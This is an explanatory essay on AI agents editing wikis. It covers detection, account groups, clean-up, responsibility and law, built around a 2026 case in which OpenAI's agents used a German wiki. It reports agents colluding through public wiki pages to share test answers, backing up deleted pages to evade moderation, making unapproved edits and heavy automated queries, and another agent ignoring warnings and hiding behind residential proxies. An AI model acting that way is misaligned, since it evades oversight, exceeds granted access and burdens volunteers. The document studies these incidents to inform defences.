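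The formula also doesn't work well for interface administrators, because the harm from one script grows for as long as it stays live. On a wiki with 5,000 visitors a minute, a bad script left live for ten minutes would reach 50,000 people. If each of them lost a minute, that one edit would waste more than 800 hours.

### Slow agents and patient accounts

A rate limit reduces only the first number in the estimate. Suppose an agent makes 20 edits a day, too few for any per-minute limit to catch. Its writing looks normal, so 60 days pass before anyone realises that some of its citations are false. Editors then have to check all 1,200 edits against their sources. At 20 minutes per edit, this takes 400 hours, which is longer than it takes to clean up after the fast bot in the table.

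A stricter limit per minute would make no difference to this agent. A limit of ten edits a day would halve the number of edits to check but also frustrate enthusiastic newcomers. Finding the agent after 30 days would save just as much time without restricting anyone else. Projects worried about slow agents should therefore put more effort into detection than into stricter rate limits.

The same agent would also reach 500 edits on its 25th day and qualify as extended confirmed on its 30th, halfway through its run. It could then edit some of the site's most disputed pages, although nobody had assessed its judgement.

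These thresholds stop people from creating an account and attacking a protected page the same afternoon. They also give other editors a chance to object to any of an account's first 500 edits. A person needs many hours to make that many edits and usually learns something about the site's rules in the process. An agent can make them with little effort from its operator, and may learn nothing from them if it starts each session without a memory of the last. A project could ask someone to review an account's edits before promoting it, as happens with administrators, but that would take more volunteer time and slow down every honest newcomer.

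### A separate group for AI agents

A project could also create a separate group for AI agents. The existing bot group both identifies a program and removes its edits from the default list. An agents' group could label the edits but keep them visible, and patrollers could filter the list to show only edits by agents. The group could have its own limits, such as 20 edits a day, no new articles and no automatic promotion. The project could also hold the group's edits until a reviewer accepts them, which would keep readers from seeing mistakes but add to the reviewers' queue.

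In July 2026, before introducing a marking for bots called "bot mode", Libera.Chat held a meeting that considered making it compulsory. Participants quickly leaned towards requiring it for bots that send messages written by language models, because this would be more transparent. They then discussed whether to require it for all bots. One proposal was to strongly recommend it instead, but there was concern that nobody could enforce a recommendation. Some thought a weakly enforced rule would be better, though participants didn't want to deliberately leave a rule weakly enforced for long. They postponed the decision until January 2027.

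A separate group would have the same weakness as Libera.Chat's marking, because only agents that declare themselves would join it. TomWikiAssist admitted what it was as soon as editors asked, and was soon blocked. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. According to The Wikipedian, it ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic seem to come from ordinary homes. *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026) covers unauthorised activity by OpenAI agents for which nobody sought approval. The group would not affect agents like these until somebody found them.

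A group with very tight limits could encourage operators to hide their agents. Suppose a declared agent can do 40% of what its operator wants, while an undeclared one can do everything if it isn't caught and nothing if it is. An operator who cares only about the result will declare the agent if the chance of being caught is above 60%. If the group allowed 80% of the work, the chance would only need to be above 20%. Real operators also care about honesty and their reputations, but the example shows why looser limits for declared agents work better when combined with good detection.

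Projects can offer declared agents benefits that don't require trusting their judgement. For example, a declared agent could skip the hCaptcha test, and editors could contact its operator about a mistake before blocking it. An agent should get these benefits only if it has a named operator who answers messages.

A separate account group for agents makes the most sense in projects that already want some help from them. English Wikipedia's guideline on AI-written text allows agents little article writing, so a new group there would mostly cover jobs such as fixing categories, and operators can already request bot approval for those. A software project that welcomes AI pull requests would have more use for a separate group. It could use the group to label agents' pull requests, limit how many each operator has open, and withhold merge rights from agent accounts.

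## Finding, undoing and answering for an agent's actions

A separate account group would contain only the agents that their operators declare. When an undeclared agent acts, people have to notice it, find out who runs it, stop it, repair the damage and decide who should answer for it. In 2026, the moderator of a small German wiki and the staff and volunteers behind Wikipedia had to do this work because of OpenAI's agents.

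### The agents on DseWiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German wiki for programmers that people have edited only about 20 times in the past decade. Agents used it as a message board to share answers to a timed test. The dates in the table come from collusion.wiki, a website by the researchers who discovered the activity, and from Willison (2026), *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

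| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents try to edit other public wikis |
| 24 May | Agents make their first edits on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and starts cleaning up |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's office addresses first appear |
| 22 June | The edits stop, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July |

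Reuters first reported the story on 4 September. Its article, which NDTV also ran as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, reports more than 15,000 edits by agents. The researchers' website gives about 17,000 for DseWiki and about 18,000 posts in total, including those on other sites. Reuters got its figure from the same researchers, so it isn't an independent check on theirs. Both could be too low, because DseWiki's history keeps only edits of more than 64 characters, and some deleted pages can't be recovered.

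It isn't clear when OpenAI found out about the incident. The researchers think employees saw the pages on 21 June and shut the agents down the next day. If so, some people at the company knew for 75 days before the public did. Reuters' unnamed sources said only that officials had learned of it "weeks ago". OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company didn't say what it had known or when.

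In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the incident a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had not done what their developers intended, and similar to cases it had already published. It added that AI companies have no clear standard for reporting such cases. OpenAI had treated its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as an ordinary security incident and publicly disclosed it the day after it began working with Hugging Face.

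This is a reason not to publish a report, but a company can privately message a wiki's moderator without an industry standard. Four unnamed people told Reuters that some investigators had met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers, when they tried to widen their inquiry. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation.

### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

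Reports about rogue agents led the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, to search its own records, and it published its findings on 5 October. Almost all the edits it attributes to OpenAI's agents were tests in sandboxes, the wikis' practice areas, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation called these "potentially malicious". Nobody had sought bot approval for any of these edits, according to Help Net Security.

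Agents also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking service that the foundation hosts. The foundation found no evidence that they had compromised its systems or data, or used its sites to coordinate with each other.

The traffic probably did more harm than the edits. The agents made millions of automated requests and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that answers questions using Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts. That service partly failed in May, when half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

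The foundation believes that the agents' queries may have contributed to the outage. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* describes the link as unconfirmed and says OpenAI has not independently verified it. The query totals can't show whether the queries contributed, because 300,000 would be a heavy load in one hour but a light one over three months. OpenAI replied that it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity, as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026).

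### Noticing an agent

To notice an agent, a project needs people who watch its activity and records they can search. DseWiki's moderator took nine days to spot the first posts. The foundation published its findings almost five months after the outage, although it has a security team and far better records than a small wiki.

Patrollers often start with the text. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI wrote about 20% of new English Wikipedia articles and drafts in late 2025, and 15 to 16% in early 2026. The share may have fallen because people submitted less AI text, perhaps because editors had become stricter, or because the text had become harder to detect.

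A change in the detector's error rate could account for the whole fall. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and the true share of AI-written pages stays at about 20%. If the detector caught 95% of AI-written pages in late 2025 but only 70% to 75% in early 2026, the estimate would drop from 20% to 15% or 16%. Ruling this out would require testing the detector on recent pages of known origin. The estimates also include text that people pasted in from a chatbot, so they don't measure how many agents were editing.

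A detector that is good enough to estimate a total can still be too unreliable for accusing one person. The chance that a flagged page really is AI-written is

s × q / (s × q + (1 − s) × f)

Here s is the share of pages that AI wrote, q is the share of AI-written pages that the detector flags, and f is the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake. With q at 95% and f at 1%, a flag is right about 96% of the time if AI wrote 20% of the pages. If a patroller uses the same detector on the work of long-standing editors, of which AI wrote perhaps 1%, a flag is right only 49% of the time, so about half of her accusations would be false.

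She can improve those odds by also looking at the account's behaviour. Suppose editing at all hours is ten times as common among agents as among people. If a flagged account does this, the chance that AI wrote its page rises from 49% to about 91%, provided the two signs are independent. They may not be, and a person who sleeps badly and writes in a stiff, formal style would show both.

Agents were easy to identify by their behaviour on DseWiki. They averaged about 77 edits an hour in the busiest week, on a wiki that people edited about twice a year. A rule that flagged any hour with more than ten edits would have caught them with hardly any false alarms. On English Wikipedia, the same rule would flag approved bots and fast human editors all day, and would miss agents that edit at a human pace, such as TomWikiAssist.

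Outsiders did much of the searching in 2026. Within hours of the report on DseWiki, according to Axios, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had his AI agent look for other sites with the same odd names and repeated phrases. A volunteer group he belongs to has since linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these sites had only a handful of such posts, and much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation. Calculating how often such a search is wrong requires knowing which posts came from agents, and often only the operator's logs would show that.

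### Finding out who runs it

A project can know that an agent made an edit and still not know whom to contact. The researchers had several clues about the agents on DseWiki, but none would have been enough alone.

About half of the agents used names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". A search for those names would have missed the other half, and anyone can choose such a name. Of the roughly 17,000 edits, 98.5% came from Microsoft Azure, a service that rents out computers. Searching for edits from Azure's addresses would have found nearly all of them but wouldn't have shown who was behind them, because many companies besides OpenAI use Azure.

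The researchers also saw that OpenAI's tool for fetching web pages usually read a page within minutes of an edit. The agents had used more than 3,700 names over six weeks, which would have been expensive for anyone outside an AI company. From 21 June, the wiki also received visits from 13 IP addresses at OpenAI's headquarters. This evidence was strong, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

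The researchers relied on DseWiki's unusually public records. The wiki publishes its visitors' network addresses, and it had so few ordinary visitors that the others stood out. But an operator can hide an agent's origin, as HermeneuticMind's operator apparently did by using home internet connections.

Many sites couldn't trace the agents' activity to its source. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gives the example of a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July. A teacher who finds strange links on a wiki has little reason to suspect an AI company. Axios reports that volunteers haven't traced the activity on most of the newly discovered sites to any company. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that even the Wikimedia Foundation complained of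 "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity".

The operator can do this with much less effort because it has records of what its agents did. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face attack and has told more than 100 organisations about agents that affected them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that this count covers notices sent by 26 September. A notice saves a site from investigating on its own, but if it arrives months later, it can't help the site stop the agent.

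### Stopping it

A site can delete an agent's pages or block its accounts or network addresses. The DseWiki moderator's deletions didn't stop the agents, which backed up pages they expected to lose. The agents continued for 20 days after the first clean-up and stopped only when OpenAI apparently intervened.

The moderator's other options needed the wiki owner's help. Making the whole wiki read-only would hardly have disrupted a site with two human edits a year, though on Wikipedia it would stop all editing. Refusing all connections from Azure would have blocked nearly all the agents' edits on DseWiki, but on a busier site it would also block useful programs that run on Azure.

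An organisation that runs the agents itself can act much faster. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was evaluating the cyber skills of OpenAI's models when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. It could do this because it controlled those machines and had people watching them, whereas the volunteers who run a wiki neither control nor monitor the machines that a stranger's agents run on.

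In August, the institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). An agent also pressured a maintainer, who refused. These were test runs, so the rate can't be used to estimate how often agents take such actions in ordinary use. The maintainer's refusal shows that a person can still be a good safeguard when an agent needs that person's consent. Agents didn't need consent from DseWiki's moderator, since anyone could edit the site.

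### What a revert can't restore

Reverting a wiki edit restores the page but doesn't notify people who have already read the error. Suppose an agent enters the wrong opening year for a bridge in an article with 400 readers a day, and a patroller reverts the change after five days. The revert takes ten seconds, but by then 2,000 people may have read the wrong year. Some may have copied it into a school essay or another website, where the patroller can't correct it.

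The two incidents did little harm to readers, because hardly anyone used DseWiki and general readers didn't see the edits to Wikimedia's sites, but they took up volunteers' and staff members' time. If the DseWiki moderator needed half a minute to find and delete each page, clearing about 100 pages a day would have taken 50 minutes. Sandbox edits are trivial to undo, and the Wikimedia Foundation spent most of its effort finding them and working out whose agents had made them.

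An outage leaves nothing to revert. People whose queries to Wikidata timed out in May had to try again later or give up, and anyone who received 20-hour-old data may not have noticed. Restarting the servers prevented further harm but did not make up for the harm already done, for which the agents may have been partly responsible.

Cleaning up can also destroy evidence. The researchers could reconstruct most, but not all, of DseWiki's deleted pages from the edit history. A project should therefore save a copy of the pages and access logs before deleting anything, even though this delays the clean-up and means storing more information about ordinary visitors.

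A mass revert can itself do damage. If an agent has changed 300 articles and people have since improved 40 of them, restoring the old versions would remove those improvements too. Someone has to review the 40 separately, which at five minutes each would take more than three hours, probably much longer than reverting the other 260 with a program.

Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation wrote that pressure from agents adds costs for both servers and people, and that the foundation, which is funded largely by donations, is already paying for the increased activity. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that employees have increasingly had to "clean up the mess left behind by AI agents". On a small wiki, the same costs fall on whoever moderates it.

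### Who should answer for the damage

Up to four parties may have had some control over what an agent did. The table compares the agents on DseWiki with the invented agent Marta runs on the mapping project.

| Party | What it controls | DseWiki | Marta's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The task, the accounts and the credentials | OpenAI | Marta |
| Model developer | How the model tends to behave | OpenAI | The company that made the model |
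| Harness maker | The tools and technical restrictions | OpenAI, apparently | The developers of her agent software |
| Approving reviewer | Whether a change takes effect | Nobody | The maintainer who merges it |

Responsibility for DseWiki is fairly simple to assign. OpenAI seems to have filled every role that anyone filled, so it couldn't blame a careless customer or someone else's software.

The parties can blame each other for what Marta's agent does. Marta should normally be the first to answer for its actions, because she chose the task, gave the agent its credentials, could have stopped it and gains the most from its work. But she may be unable to pay for serious damage, or she may be impossible to find. The operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer could not be found for days.

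The model's developer is easier to find and has more money. It can train a model to stop when asked, and it may be able to link an agent's requests to a customer's account. But it may not know what a particular wiki allows or what Marta told her agent. If developers had to pay for every customer's misuse, they might refuse to serve small operators, including volunteers who run useful bots. It seems fairer to hold the developer responsible for behaviour that appears across many customers' agents, or that it knew about and didn't correct.

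A harness maker should answer for restrictions that don't work as described. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have read-only access to the web, and that restriction failed. But volunteers also write agent software and give it away, and making them pay for the damage would shift the cost from one group of volunteers to another.

The maintainer who merges Marta's change has to explain that decision to the rest of the project. He shouldn't have to compensate anyone for a fault he missed, because he reviews without pay and didn't create the risk. If he merged the change without reading it, the project could reasonably take away his right to merge.

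Deciding who was at fault also requires evidence, and the operator usually holds most of it. The researchers could read what the agents wrote on DseWiki, but not their instructions or internal reasoning. OpenAI set the terms when it brought in outside investigators to examine the Hugging Face attack. Nolan reports that their review covered roughly one week and that they had only a few days at the company's offices. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access. Their findings may still be accurate, but an affected wiki would rely on evidence chosen by the company it was complaining about.

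Losses can also be too small for any one site to have much reason to pursue a claim, even when the total is large. Suppose a company's agents affect 100 sites, each of which spends ten hours finding and undoing the damage, and the company could have prevented it all with 200 hours of work. Prevention would save 800 hours overall, but if no site pursues a claim, the company pays for none of the 1,000 hours. A fixed charge for each affected site, or a fund that companies pay into, could solve this without 100 separate disputes. Someone would still have to decide which sites qualify, and rejecting unfounded claims would take time.

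OpenAI's commitments so far are mainly about disclosure. In September, it promised a framework for reporting misalignment within weeks, and said that it was notifying the parties its models had affected and working with dozens of regulators. In its statement on DseWiki, it did not offer to pay for the clean-up. On the day the Wikimedia Foundation published its findings, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, argued in a Politico interview, reported by Greig, that people should put up with some harm in return for AI's benefits. People might accept that bargain for themselves, but it is harder to defend when the benefits go to a company and its customers while volunteers elsewhere have to delete the pages.

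### Recognising agents without exposing people

Deckelmann asks AI companies to make their systems easy to identify, and also wants non-profit website owners to be able to choose how those systems use their sites. Owners could then refuse agents as well as recognise them. Some security specialists would leave more of the work to the sites. Jamie Beckland of APIContext told Infosecurity Magazine that every organisation with a public service must now be able to recognise, manage and, if necessary, block agents. That may be good advice for a company, but it would be a lot of work for a teacher who runs a chemistry wiki.

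A program can send its name and a contact address with every request, in a line called the user agent. Wikimedia lists a user-agent policy among its longstanding rules for automated traffic. An operator can also publish the network addresses its agents use, so a site can check whether the name is genuine.

OpenAI already does this for its page-fetching tool, which is how the researchers could attribute 380,901 requests to it in June. DseWiki could have recognised and refused those requests, but the edits came from Azure addresses that didn't identify OpenAI. On a busier site, refusing the tool would also have affected ordinary people who ask ChatGPT to look something up.

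An agent that ignores other restrictions may also leave off its label. The operator's network equipment should therefore add the label to every request after the agent sends it, so that the agent can't remove it. Labelling would have made OpenAI's agents much easier to deal with, but it works only if the operator is willing to comply, so it won't stop someone from deliberately hiding an agent.

Naming an agent's operator can threaten privacy when the operator is an individual rather than a company. Wikipedia lets people edit under pseudonyms, and some have good reasons to, such as an employer or government that wouldn't like their edits. Gizmodo reports that TomWikiAssist's operator objected to editors' attempts to identify him. But editors can't get an agent's instructions corrected without somebody to write to.

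Projects can usually avoid this conflict by asking for a contact instead of a legal name. On Wikipedia, the operator's account linked from a bot's page can be pseudonymous, as long as a person reads and answers the messages. This is enough for most mistakes, but if an operator disappears after doing serious harm, the project can block the account but can't hold the person behind it accountable. A project could ask operators of powerful bots to give their names in confidence to a few trusted members, but it would then have to protect that list.

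Investigations also expose people who have done nothing wrong. The public log that revealed OpenAI's visits to DseWiki records everyone else's visits too, and the researchers warn readers about this before they follow the link. They also removed personal information from their copy of the data. If patrollers rely on a text detector that is right only half the time, many of the people they ask to prove they are human will be innocent, and some could prove it only by giving up their anonymity. A project should ask about the edits first, since an editor who can explain her sources doesn't need to reveal who she is.

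### What the law requires

Under Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, those that could pose a "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe ones within two. Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI about DseWiki, but wouldn't say when it arrived.

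If the incident counted as serious and the 15 days began when OpenAI's employees apparently first visited the wiki, the deadline would have been 6 July, though both assumptions are open to dispute. The report goes to a regulator, so a wiki's moderator may not hear about the incident. The duty to report also doesn't extend to an individual operator such as Marta.

No US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told her that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover them, and that voluntary disclosure has limits. At a Senate hearing around the end of September, members of both parties suggested making AI companies liable for the damage their agents cause, which would be a bigger change than requiring them to report it.

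Laws against hacking may already apply to some cases. A non-profit has sued OpenAI, claiming that the attack on Hugging Face broke California's hacking law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Such a law is better suited to a break-in than to unwanted edits to a wiki that anyone may edit.

The AI Act also requires human oversight, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. An agent that edits a wiki or fixes bugs would not normally count as high-risk, however much autonomy its operator gives it. It could if its operator also used it for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. The oversight requirement would then protect the applicants, but it would not give the projects' maintainers a right to approve the agent's actions there.
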